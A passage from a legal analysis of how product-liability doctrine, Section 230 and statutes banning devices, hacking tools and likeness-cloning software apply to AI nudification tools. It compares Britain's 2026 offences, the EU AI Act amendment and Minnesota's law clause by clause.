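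Product liability claims face other obstacles. The law developed around physical injury and fits humiliation poorly. A company may argue that software is not a product, or that the user's wrongdoing caused the harm. The first argument has not stopped every suit. The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* reports that in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Megan Garcia's claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, including claims that its app was defective.

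The California case had not reached the question of Grok's design when KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, described it in *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* in the second half of 2026. xAI wanted Judge P. Casey Pitts to send the four plaintiffs' case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. The company argued that three of the plaintiffs had accepted X's terms, which require users to sue in northern Texas, by clicking "Got it" and continuing to use their accounts. The fourth, who alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child, is not alleged to be an X user. Pitts rejected xAI's attempt to stop the plaintiffs from using pseudonyms.

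A design-defect rule lets a court judge a whole system, including its safeguards, without banning the model. Its main drawback for victims is that it applies only after someone has been harmed. For developers, the main drawback is that two juries may disagree about the same filter. The rule also suits hosted systems better than open-weight models. Users can remove a separate filter from an open-weight model, so the alternative design would have to be built into the weights, for example by training without sexual pictures.

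### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives American internet companies a further defence by preventing courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The immunity does not cover intellectual property claims or federal prosecutions, so it does not affect copyright plaintiffs, but it may be an obstacle for victims suing over intimate images. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects a suit that three Tennessee teenagers filed against xAI in March to test how far the immunity extends.

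Under Section 230, a company loses immunity for content if it is "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. X can plausibly claim immunity when a user uploads a picture made elsewhere. When Grok makes the picture and posts it from its own account, xAI has to argue that the user created it by supplying the photograph and the request. That argument is weak for nudification, since the user did not supply the nude body. The Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review observes that courts usually limit deepfake claims to the individual offenders because Section 230 protects platforms offering generative AI, but this describes hosting images better than generating them. In a 2023 hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would fall outside the immunity, though the Court did not rule on the point.

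In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley argue that AI companies should not have blanket immunity, and that whether a company is immune in a given case depends on how its system works. A system that finds a web page and quotes it is close to a search engine, while one that invents an accusation against a real person has contributed the harmful part itself. Many systems both quote existing pages and invent claims.

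Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley add that losing the immunity does not make a company liable. A plaintiff must still prove an underlying wrong, and wrongs such as defamation or aiding a crime often depend on what the defendant knew or intended. A model has no intentions in the legal sense, and its developer may never have foreseen the output. They also warn courts to consider what designs their rulings will encourage. For example, if a company is immune only when its model quotes existing text, it has reason to build a system that repeats a false claim word for word rather than one that tries to correct it.

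## Older statutes that ban devices and software

For decades, legislatures have banned certain tools without banning everything that could serve the same purpose. A ban on bugging devices has to allow the sale of microphones, and a ban on drug pipes has to allow the sale of tobacco pipes. Drafters have usually made these distinctions by adding a few qualifying words, which courts have then had to apply to products the drafters did not foresee.

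### Breaking copy protection

In 1998 the US Congress made it illegal to supply tools for getting round the technical locks on copyrighted works. The ban, section 1201 of title 17, appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*. It covers any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" that meets one of three tests:

- **Design:** the tool is "primarily designed or produced" to circumvent a lock.
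- **Limited purpose:** it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" other than circumvention.
- **Marketing:** the supplier, or someone acting in concert with the supplier, markets it for circumvention.

A tool is banned if it meets any one of these conditions. Substantial lawful use protected Sony from liability for the Betamax video recorder, but it does not protect a tool that its maker designed to break digital locks.

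Film studios encrypt DVDs so that only licensed players can show them. A program called DeCSS removed the encryption, and the hacker magazine *2600* posted it online. Its defenders said programmers had written it so that people could watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), a federal court in New York found that the program was designed primarily to circumvent the encryption, and held that the programmers' reasons for doing so were immaterial.

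321 Studios had a more sympathetic case. It sold DVD-copying programs for making backups, and many of its customers probably wanted them only for that. In 2004 a federal court in California held that how customers used their copies was no defence for the company, which closed within months. In both cases the courts applied the design test to the program's immediate function, unlocking a disc, rather than to the viewer's purpose. That works when the immediate function is narrow. But an image model's immediate function is making pictures, and a court would have to decide how specifically to describe that function before applying the test.

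The statute restricts suppliers more than users. *§ 3.02 Digital Millennium Copyright Act* explains that Congress banned breaking a lock that controls access to a work, but not one that only limits copying, because it wanted to preserve fair use. It banned tools for breaking either kind. A teacher may therefore break a copying lock to make a lawful excerpt, but nobody may sell her the software to do it. The Librarian of Congress also grants exemptions every three years to people who need access for lawful purposes, but these don't cover suppliers. Encryption researchers may build their own tools, but may share them only with collaborators and people verifying their results. Drafters who want to protect a lawful use therefore also need to protect someone who supplies the tools for it.

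In the same statute, Congress required most new analogue videocassette recorders to respond to a copy-control signal, a requirement close to the jamming feature Justice Blackmun had suggested in 1984. It exempted Beta machines until Americans bought 1,000 of them in a year. Such a rule is much easier to obey than a test of purpose because engineers know exactly which safeguard to install, but it requires a safeguard that works and that Congress can specify in the statute.

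### The Yout case

Yout is a website that lets people save YouTube streams as files. After the Recording Industry Association of America had Google remove many links to the site, Yout sued for a ruling that its service was lawful. It lost in 2022 and appealed.

The RIAA maintains that Yout meets all three tests. According to TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court’s Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*, it argues that Yout exists to make local copies, earns its revenue from downloading, and calls itself a stream recorder while using the first four letters of YouTube's name. Yout has some lawful uses, such as saving the audio of one's own videos. Beach, Getzelman and Webb report that after *Cox*, Yout told the appeals court that the Supreme Court's "tailored" test was relevant, while the RIAA replied that *Cox* concerned judge-made liability, not this statute. The RIAA's argument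 is stronger, because section 1201 expressly leaves contributory liability as it was, so Congress evidently considered it separate from liability under the statute.

The appeal is mostly about whether YouTube's "rolling cipher", a changing code that software must work out to fetch a video file, controls access to videos that anyone can watch free of charge. A California magistrate judge held that it can, Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA* reports. The answer matters to AI companies because record companies accuse them of ripping YouTube for training data. In April 2026 a judge let such a claim proceed against the music generator Udio, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026). Udio's rival Suno argued that the cipher only limits copying, a kind of control that users may lawfully circumvent, but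 the judge in that case let the record companies add the claim, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno* (2026).

The lawyers in *Yout* are arguing more about what counts as the forbidden act than about what "primarily" means. A ban on image generators is open to the same argument about what counts as an intimate image.

### Bugging devices and drug pipes

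The federal wiretap law of 1968 bans making, possessing or selling a device if the person knows, or has reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of communications. The Senate committee behind the law intended the ban for a narrow group of devices, such as a transmitter disguised as the olive in a martini. The committee explained in its report that the ban would not cover a device merely because it was small or because someone could adapt it for eavesdropping.

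The federal wiretap law's ban on devices "primarily useful" for secret interception worked well for transmitters disguised as olives, but less well for satellite television decoders that people modified in the 1980s to watch channels without paying. A federal appeals court decided in 1991 that the ban didn't cover the modified decoders, then overruled itself a year later. The unmodified decoder was plainly lawful, so the later ruling depended on treating the modified one as a new device with its own primary use.

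Prosecutors later applied the wiretap law to software. StealthGenie was a phone app that secretly passed on calls and messages. According to the business plan of its seller, Hammad Akbar, most customers would be people who suspected their partners of cheating. Akbar pleaded guilty in 2014 and paid a $500,000 fine. A parent or an employer could have used the same functions with the phone user's agreement, but the app hid itself, which is hard to explain if the user has agreed. Akbar had also advertised the app, and the law separately bans advertising any device, even an ordinary one, for secret interception.

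Laws on drug paraphernalia raised the question of whether the purpose that counts is the manufacturer's, the retailer's or the customer's. The village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called Flipside challenged the ordinance, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). The Court read "designed for use" as referring to the features the manufacturer gave the item, and "marketed for use" as referring to the retailer's deliberate display and promotion. Flipside, for example, had placed pipes near books and magazines about drugs. Under this reading, a retailer could bring a paper clip under the ordinance by selling it to hold joints, but a customer's decision to use it that way would not make it paraphernalia.

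*Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994) concerned a federal ban on items "primarily intended or designed for use" with drugs. The Court held that "primarily intended" refers to how customers generally are likely to use an item, not to the seller's state of mind. It thought some items, such as bongs, had no other use except contrived ones, such as holding flowers. The Court also required that the seller know that customers in general are likely to use the goods with drugs, although the text did not spell this out. The prosecution does not have to prove that the seller wanted them to, or knew what any particular buyer would do.

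This creates a two-step test, first of the object and then of the seller's knowledge. The knowledge requirement protects a shopkeeper who doesn't know what an odd-looking pipe is for, but it does little for a seller who knows the trade well. That seller's protection depends entirely on the first step.

### Hacking tools

Security testers break into computers with the owner's permission, and they use the same programs as criminals. Nmap, for example, lists the machines on a network and the services each one runs, which is useful to both administrators and intruders.

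Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, requires states to criminalise supplying a device or program "designed or adapted primarily" for committing computer offences, if the supplier acts without right and intends someone to use it for an offence. According to the official explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every tool and relying on intent alone. Article 6 therefore requires both a primarily criminal design and criminal intent. It also states that authorised testing is not an offence.

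Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, in force since 2008, takes the approach the treaty's drafters had rejected and applies to any "article", including any program. Supplying an article is an offence if the supplier intends it for use in computer crime, or merely believes "that it is likely to be used" that way. Security researchers objected at once, because anyone who publishes a popular network scanner believes that some stranger will misuse it, and the section contains no exemption for testing.

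The Crown Prosecution Service responded with guidance that told prosecutors to ask whether the article was developed primarily and deliberately for crime, whether it was sold through legitimate channels, whether it had many users and whether it was widely used for lawful purposes. They should also consider whether the supplier had circulated it to a vetted list of professionals or posted it openly. These questions restored much of the design and use tests that Parliament had left out. They reassured companies with established products more than they reassured lone researchers, whose new tools have no users yet and who normally publish them openly. Guidance also binds prosecutors only loosely, and the Service can change it without a vote in Parliament.

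Prosecutors have pursued clearer cases. Adam Mudd, who admitted supplying such an article, ran a service that customers used for more than 1.7 million attacks on websites and other computers. Germany's narrower law also worried researchers, until the Constitutional Court explained in 2009 that it covers programs made for a criminal purpose, not programs that could merely be used for one.

### Voices and faces

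Laws on digital likeness borrowed these formulas. The Tennessee General Assembly passed the first in 2024, after imitations of famous singers spread online. The *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (ELVIS Act) lets people sue anyone who supplies a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is producing "a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness". The supplier must know that the individual did not authorise making that likeness available.

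The words "or function" matter because they let a claimant rely on what the tool mainly does without proving why anyone built it. The word "particular" may matter more. A voice model trained to sing like one star fits the clause exactly, but a service that clones whichever voice a customer uploads does not have the function of copying a particular individual until someone uses it. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reads the clause as covering developers of voice-cloning tools, as the legislature probably intended. Wilson Sonsini is more cautious about how courts will read it. *From Graceland to Capitol Hill* reports that courts issued no opinions on the Act in its first year.

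The U.S. Senate's bill, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), follows section 1201 closely. It would give everyone a property right in their voice and visual likeness, and would ban supplying a product that meets a design, limited-purpose or marketing test. In each test, the forbidden function is producing a digital replica of "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation. Suppliers would be liable only if they had actual knowledge or wilfully avoided it. For most platforms hosting other people's products, a formal notice or court order would take the place of knowledge. An individual who broke the tool ban would owe at least $5,000 per product, and a company that is not an online service at least $25,000.

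The bill uses the word "capable" to protect suppliers. Under a heading about products "capable of producing digital replicas", it shields them from liability for replicas that other people publish, unless the product itself meets one of the three tests. This comes close to codifying *Sony*. The bill would also preserve state-law claims over products merely "capable" of producing replicas if those claims existed on 2 January 2025, a date condition that the ELVIS Act meets.

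The bill's tool ban may not cover ordinary undressing apps because of the words "specifically identified". These apps work on any photograph, and only the user identifies the victim. A court could read "individuals" broadly, but a defendant would have a reasonable argument that Congress meant tools made to imitate named people.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass it without a formal vote, which any senator can prevent. Ted Cruz objected, citing satire and the AI-generated videos President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill does exempt satire and parody, except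 in sexually explicit replicas. In EFF's *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) objects that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if both chambers do not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Four families of wording

The formulas fall into four families, which most of these statutes combine.

| Family | Typical words | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Whom it tends to miss |
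|---|---|---|---|
| Design | "primarily designed"; "designed for use" | That the maker gave the tool features for the forbidden function | Makers of general tools that happen to do the forbidden job well |
| Predominant use | "limited commercially significant purpose"; "primarily useful" | That the tool's other uses, actual or likely, are minor | Suppliers of broad products, however much harm the minority use does |
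| Marketing | "marketed for use" | Advertising, instructions or display that promote the forbidden use | Discreet sellers, and free tools that users recommend to one another |
| Knowledge or intent | "intending"; "believing that it is likely" | What the supplier knew, believed or wanted | Suppliers who stay ignorant or leave no record of their thinking |

An app sold to undress people in photographs meets the design test and usually the marketing test, even if its seller labels it as art, because a court can examine what the app does with an ordinary picture. A general image model with open weights meets neither test if its developer built and advertised it for ordinary work. It would also fall outside a predominant-use test if a tenth of its users made intimate images of real people, even though a widely used model would then have a great many victims. Of the four families of test, only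 knowledge might cover that developer, and only if worded as broadly as Britain's "likely to be used", which would also cover the publisher of a network scanner.

Section 1201 joins its tests with "or", so a supplier has to pass all of them, and 321 Studios' lawful customers could not make up for its product's prohibited design. Article 6 joins design and intent with "and", so it does not cover a researcher with no criminal purpose who writes a program for breaking into computers, or a criminal who passes on an ordinary administrator's tool.

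## Three laws of 2026 on image generators, clause by clause

A ban on undressing software raises the same difficulty as bans on bugging devices and hacking tools, because a program that can undress a colleague may also retouch wedding photographs. The British Parliament focused mainly on what a tool is for. The EU added a test of what a system reliably produces and how well its provider guards it, and Minnesota's legislators looked at how much skill the user needs. Britain has two offences, with different rules on precautions.

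| | Britain, section 72 | Britain, section 99 | European Union | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering the tool | Making, adapting, supplying or offering the tool | Putting the system on the market or into service, or using it | Letting users nudify pictures, doing it for them, or advertising the service |
| Which tools | Those made or adapted for creating sexual abuse images of children | Those that a reasonable person would think are for creating fake intimate images | Those intended for prohibited material, and those that foreseeably produce it and lack adequate safeguards | Those that nudify pictures without requiring skill from the user |
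| Do precautions protect the provider? | No | Yes, if the provider proves that it took all reasonable steps | Yes, if they are adequate and the system is not intended for prohibited material | The Act does not mention them |
| Maximum penalty | 5 years in prison | 3 years in prison | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover | $500,000 for each access, download or use, plus damages |
| Status | Not in force in late July 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Effective 1 August 2026; a federal appeals court halted it in October |

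### Tools for making abuse images of children

*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) contains the stricter British offence. It criminalises making or adapting a thing for use in creating sexual abuse images of children, and possessing or supplying a thing "made or adapted for use" in that way. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence can cover an app, a set of weights, an adapter or a website. It also covers tools that only help to create the images. The images need not look real, because the definition includes drawings and similar pictures of children that British law already forbids.

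Only this offence punishes possession. Police who find such a tool on a suspect's computer do not have to prove that the suspect made a picture with it or gave it to anyone, which helps when the supplier is abroad or the pictures are gone. Punishing possession also makes the definition of the tool very important, because anyone who has downloaded a general image model may possess something that could produce such pictures.

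The definition covers a tool only if somebody made or adapted it for creating abuse images. The developer of an ordinary image model has not done that, even if a determined user could get such an image out of it. A model fine-tuned for these images is clearly "adapted" for them. Section 72 has no defence for a provider that took precautions. If "for use" meant "capable of use", every developer whose filters had a gap, and everyone who had downloaded the model, could face five years in prison. Parliament can hardly have meant that, so the missing defence is a reason to read the definition narrowly.

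The section does not specify whether one purpose among several is enough. It also does not specify whether a court should consider what the maker wanted or what users generally do. These gaps will make some cases hard to decide, such as one where someone fine-tunes a model on adult pornography, knows that some users want pictures of children and does nothing to stop them. The US Supreme Court had to decide whose purpose counts when it interpreted the ban on drug pipes, and British courts may have to do the same here.

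The defences mostly protect people who come across a tool by accident. Someone who received it without asking has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone charged with possessing or supplying it also has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was. The maker has no such defence. Separate exemptions cover police work, the intelligence services and Ofcom's online safety staff.

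Parliament did not bring section 72 into force when the Act became law. The section still had no start date in late July 2026, a month after section 99 began to apply, so anyone relying on it should check for a later commencement order.

### Tools for making fake intimate images

*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* covers "generators of purported intimate images", meaning things for creating fake intimate pictures of a person. It is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as such a generator, but not to own one.

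The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the seller supplied the product for that use, so a seller can't avoid liability just by describing it innocently. If an app is sold as an art tool but its main button undresses whoever is in the photograph, a jury can conclude that the seller supplied it for that purpose. The jury can consider the app's name, advertising and interface, and probably what customers do with it. The prosecutor doesn't need an email admitting the purpose, so discreet sellers gain less here than they do under the American rule on inducement.

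The test is much less certain for a general-purpose model. A company that launches an ordinary photo editor does not supply it for use as a generator just because a few customers manage to make nudes. But suppose the company later learns that a tenth of its editing requests are attempts to undress women, most of them successful, and leaves the feature running because it brings in subscribers. A reasonable person might well conclude that the company now supplies the editor partly for that purpose. In *Cox* the US Supreme Court refused to infer intent from such knowledge, but under section 99 a British jury may be free to do so.

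Consent is not part of the definition of the offence, so an app that makes fake nudes only of its own paying users is still a generator. Its owner has to rely on the defence, which means proving that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the app to make such images without consent. Under English law, the owner must show that this is more likely than not.

The word "all" makes the defence demanding. A provider might reject requests containing certain words but never check the finished pictures, although each check would cost a fraction of a penny. The prosecution can point to that omission, and the provider's other precautions will not complete the defence. But a provider that did everything reasonable is not guilty, even if some images got through. The section does not list any steps. Steps that are reasonable for a company that hosts its model may be impossible for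 a developer that has released the weights, and the statute does not mention the difference.

Separate protection applies to services that host other people's files. A service that stores a generator for a user commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and, once it finds out, promptly removes it or blocks access. This would cover a site where users share adapters, at least until someone reports one. It would not cover a company's own image generator, because the company, not a user, provided it. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty too. An offender sentenced to at least 12 months also comes under the rules for registering sex offenders.

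Both British offences cover acts abroad by British nationals and by companies formed in the United Kingdom. A foreign company, such as the Hong Kong seller of CrushAI, would be liable only if it committed the offence in England or Wales. Supplying an app to a customer in London may well qualify, though the Act does not specify where an online supply takes place, and arresting anyone for it would be difficult.

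### The EU's two tests for providers

The EU added its ban to a bill that mainly simplified the AI Act and postponed some of its duties. In talks among the member states, Belgium's digital minister, Vanessa Matz, backed what became known as the "Grok amendment", according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The European Parliament approved the bill in June, according to its announcement *AI Act* (2026). The bill became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which adds two items to Article 5, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices.

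Point (ba) concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Point (bb) concerns systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It makes an exception where national law recognises a right to produce the material, for example in a criminal investigation or when testers check whether a system complies with the ban.

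Paragraph 1a limits those points, which taken alone would outlaw any system that ever produced one such picture. A provider may not put a system on the market or into service if the system's intended purpose is to produce prohibited material. Under the AI Act, the intended purpose depends on what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so this test catches providers who are open about what they offer.

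The other test is aimed at general systems and discreet sellers, and it does not depend on the provider's intent. It applies if the system's design, training, capabilities or features make prohibited material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", the user can get that material without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Each part removes some systems from the ban. If one picture in a million shows a recognisable woman undressed by chance and nobody can get the result again, it is not reproducible. A result that a request produces nine times out of ten is plainly reproducible, but the regulation gives no figure for the cases in between. A user who retrains a model has probably modified it significantly, and one who only rewords a request has not modified it at all, but loading an adapter is harder to classify.

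The test is close to the compromise that Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann proposed for AlgorithmWatch, which would have spared systems whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass. The enacted wording is stricter in one respect. A user might need weeks of rewording prompts to get past a filter, without making any technical change to the system. AlgorithmWatch's proposal would have counted that effort in the provider's favour, but the regulation does not treat it as modification, so the provider would have to argue that the result was not foreseeable or that its safeguards were adequate anyway.

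The EU prohibition includes the absence of safeguards as an element, whereas section 99 makes their presence a defence. An EU authority will therefore have to show that the safeguards were inadequate before it can fine the provider of a general system. In practice, the provider will need good records, because its measures must "demonstrably" work.

The EU regulates later in a product's life than Britain does. In Britain, it is a crime to make a tool for use as a generator. Recital 12, part of the EU regulation's explanatory preamble, states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to make such material. A laboratory in Paris could therefore build a model without safeguards and would breach the ban only if it supplied the model as part of a system or used it for the forbidden purpose.

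### What makes a safeguard adequate

Recital 12 gives examples of measures a provider might use: removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse, limiting which prompts and outputs the system allows, classifying and filtering content, restricting use, detecting abuse, and acting on reports from the public. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives clients a similar list. A provider that adopts all the measures in the recital can still break the law if they do not work.

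Under the recital, measures must be reasonable for the particular system and adequate, meaning they match the state of the art and demonstrably "prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. The assessment must include known misuse and foreseeable attempts to get around the measures.

Requiring providers to match the state of the art makes each provider's obligation depend on what the rest of the industry does. A filter that was among the best in 2026 may be inadequate in 2028 because competitors have improved theirs, even if it blocks as many requests as before. This is a sensible rule for a fast-moving technology, since the legislature doesn't have to name a filter that will soon be obsolete. But a small company may struggle to find out what the state of the art is, because leading providers keep details of their filters secret to make them harder to evade. An entire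 industry could also have poor filters, which is presumably why the recital requires measures both to work and to match the state of the art.

The recital is also less strict than the article it explains. Paragraph 1a requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts ones that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but do not let them override its articles. A court will probably read "reliably" as something short of "always", because no filter on a general image model is perfect and requiring perfection would effectively ban the models. Testers and, eventually, judges will have to decide how reliable the safeguards must be.

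The wording leaves unclear whether a provider may supply a system when the only adequate measure would be unreasonable. For example, a medical illustration system needs to draw realistic bodies, so training it without nudity would ruin it. If filters fail to prevent misuse, a literal reading of the article forbids supplying the system because it lacks measures that are both reasonable and adequate. But the recital emphasizes what suits the specific system, which favors permitting supply. A cautious provider would restrict such a system to verified professionals.

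Safeguards also have to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about. A system that was lawful at release can therefore become unlawful if the provider ignores reports of a bypass. If a company keeps control of its system through a website or platform, the recital suggests that it track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. For other releases, including open-source ones, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider distributed the system.

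If the ban had applied in January 2026, Grok's nude images would have been a fairly easy case. Users could repeatedly get sexual pictures by asking in plain words, competitors had stricter filters, and the company knew what was happening. But most of the argument would have been about which of Grok's pictures the ban covers.

### Which pictures count

Many of the bikini pictures that started the Grok scandal are outside the EU ban. Recital 12 excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity, an exclusion that also protects apps for trying on clothes. Exposed buttocks do count as intimate parts, so the cut of the swimwear may matter. The British and Minnesota definitions are broader. British law on intimate images treats a person covered only by underwear as exposed, though it is arguable whether this includes bikinis. Minnesota's list of intimate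 parts, taken from its law on sexual offences, includes the groin and inner thigh.

The EU ban applies only if the person depicted is identifiable and the depiction is realistic. Realism refers to the face, voice or body, not the scene, so setting a nude picture of a politician on the moon would not make it lawful. The ban does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies or imaginary people. A system may brighten an existing nude photograph or change its background if it does not expose more of the body or alter the sexual activity shown.

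Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the particular picture. A person who agreed to be photographed in underwear has not agreed to a nude version. The provider of a system intended for intimate pictures should have a way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. AlgorithmWatch had asked for such checks in every tool that edits pictures of real people, which would have burdened ordinary photo editors much more. The recital allows for medical cases, such as when a doctor may need an image of an unconscious patient.

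The ban on use applies only to a "deployer" who uses a system for the purpose of making prohibited material, so it excludes accidental output and allows lawful work on a system with weak safeguards. The AI Act also excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity from its definition of a deployer. A pupil at home who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate would therefore not break this ban, though the pupil may commit a crime under national law. The app's provider would still be liable.

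### The first days of the European ban

National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. The AI Office alone enforces the rules for systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. The Commission also has sole power over systems embedded in the largest online platforms. It would therefore handle Grok on X, while national authorities would handle most small undressing apps that run on someone else's model.

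Some of those authorities are not ready to enforce the ban. The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for doing so. Belgium had picked its postal and telecommunications regulator for the central role, but its parliament had not yet voted on the necessary law.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day into the ban, that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites remained accessible in the EU. This fits the expectation that sellers outside Europe will wait to see whether anyone pursues them, but one day is too short to judge a law, and the ban does not itself block websites.

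The European Commission began with the services through which people find the apps. On 2 December, it announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. It sent these requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so they are not yet enforcement of the new ban.

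The maximum fines may deter small sellers less than large ones. The AI Act lets authorities fine a large company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two. A company selling an undressing app, with an annual turnover of €2 million, could be fined at most €140,000. People can also complain to the authorities or, according to the Commission, enforce the ban directly in court.

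Providers must comply before the guidance is final. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans. The Commission published a draft supplement on the day the bans began to apply and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

### Minnesota's exemption for skilled users

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service from nudifying a picture on a user's behalf, or doing anything to "allow a user to access, download, or use" the service to nudify one. A picture is nudified if someone has altered or generated it to show an intimate part that the original did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to an identifiable individual.

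The definition does not mention consent, so a service breaks the law if it lets a woman make a nude version of her own photograph. She is the only private person who could sue over that picture, so a lawsuit is unlikely, but the attorney general could still seek a penalty. The definition also refers to an "original". If a user types an actor's name and a model generates a nude from the name alone, there may be no original photograph to compare it with. The British and EU definitions don't have this problem.

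Nobody may advertise or promote such a service, whether or not they own it. The EU ban does not cover promotion. Shultz and colleagues wanted the EU's rules to cover what they call "gateway" sites, pages that place a politician's biography or portrait beside a link to an undressing app. These sites promote an AI system but do not obviously put one on the market.

The Act does not require the owner to know or intend anything, and it has no defence for owners who use safeguards. The provider's best argument rests on the verb "allow". In ordinary speech, a company that blocks undressing requests does not allow the one that gets through. But a court could read the verb strictly, so that a company allows whatever its service does for users. The rest of the Act gives the provider little help, since legislators who wanted to reward precautions could easily have written a clause about them. xAI has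 challenged the Act in federal court.

Minnesota's law deals with general tools by exempting any service that "requires the technical skill of a user". It defines technical skill as the "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" by a human who directs or controls the output. The exemption most obviously benefits traditional photo-editing software, which a patient expert can use to paint a false body by hand.

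The exemption makes more sense if the law is meant to limit the number of fakes than if it is meant to prevent convincing ones. A skilled retoucher may produce a better forgery than an app does, and the woman in the picture suffers no less because it took him longer. But few people have the skill or patience to make such pictures by hand, whereas an app lets a schoolboy make 30 in an evening. On that view, the legislature banned the tools that make faking easy and exempted the difficult ones because banning those would prevent few fakes and greatly burden photographers and designers.

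Even so, skill is a poor test for exempting modern software. An editor that has both hand tools and a text box for requesting changes does not require skill, because the user can choose the text box. Adding that text box may therefore remove the whole program's exemption. Programs that took skill in 2020 now do the same work from a typed sentence, and more of them will lose the exemption as they improve, even if their makers' intentions stay the same. A developer might even keep a tool hard to use to stay within the law.

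The same clause may give a hosted service a defence. If its filters stop every plain request and only an ingenious user can get past them, the company can argue that nudifying a picture with its service requires skill. This argument is weak because the skill must go into controlling the output, which is different from getting past a filter. It would also fail once someone posted the method online, since others could then copy it without skill.

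*Act Summary* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), written for the Minnesota House, describes the exemption more loosely than the Act does. At one point it refers to "substantial application of the technology", which almost any use of an image generator might satisfy. A court will apply the enacted words, which require individualised skill and judgment.

A person whose picture someone has nudified can claim up to three times their actual damages, including for mental anguish, as well as punitive damages and legal fees. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The money goes to services for crime victims.

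### A leaking filter under each law

These differences matter most to a careful provider whose safeguards fail. Suppose a company runs a general photo editor with good filters. A user finds a prompt that usually produces nude pictures of real people and posts it on a forum. The company hears about it the next day and fixes the filters six days later. By then, 400 people in Minnesota, Britain and the EU have each made one picture.

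In Britain, a jury would probably find that the company did not supply its editor for use as a generator. If the jury disagreed, the company would have to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps, and the prosecutor would ask why it had not switched off photo editing for those six days. Section 72 would apply only if somebody had made or adapted the editor to produce abuse images of children.

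The EU authority would start from the fact that the outcome was reproducible and needed no technical modification. Its decision would then depend on whether the company's filters matched the best available and whether the company corrected the fault quickly enough. The regulation sets no deadline for corrections. Six days might be acceptable for a new, obscure bypass but would look slow for one already circulating widely.

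If 100 of the 400 pictures fell under Minnesota's law, the maximum penalty would be $50 million. The quality of the filters and the speed of the repair would help the company only if a judge considered them when interpreting the word "allow" or setting the penalty.

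## Free speech and vagueness challenges

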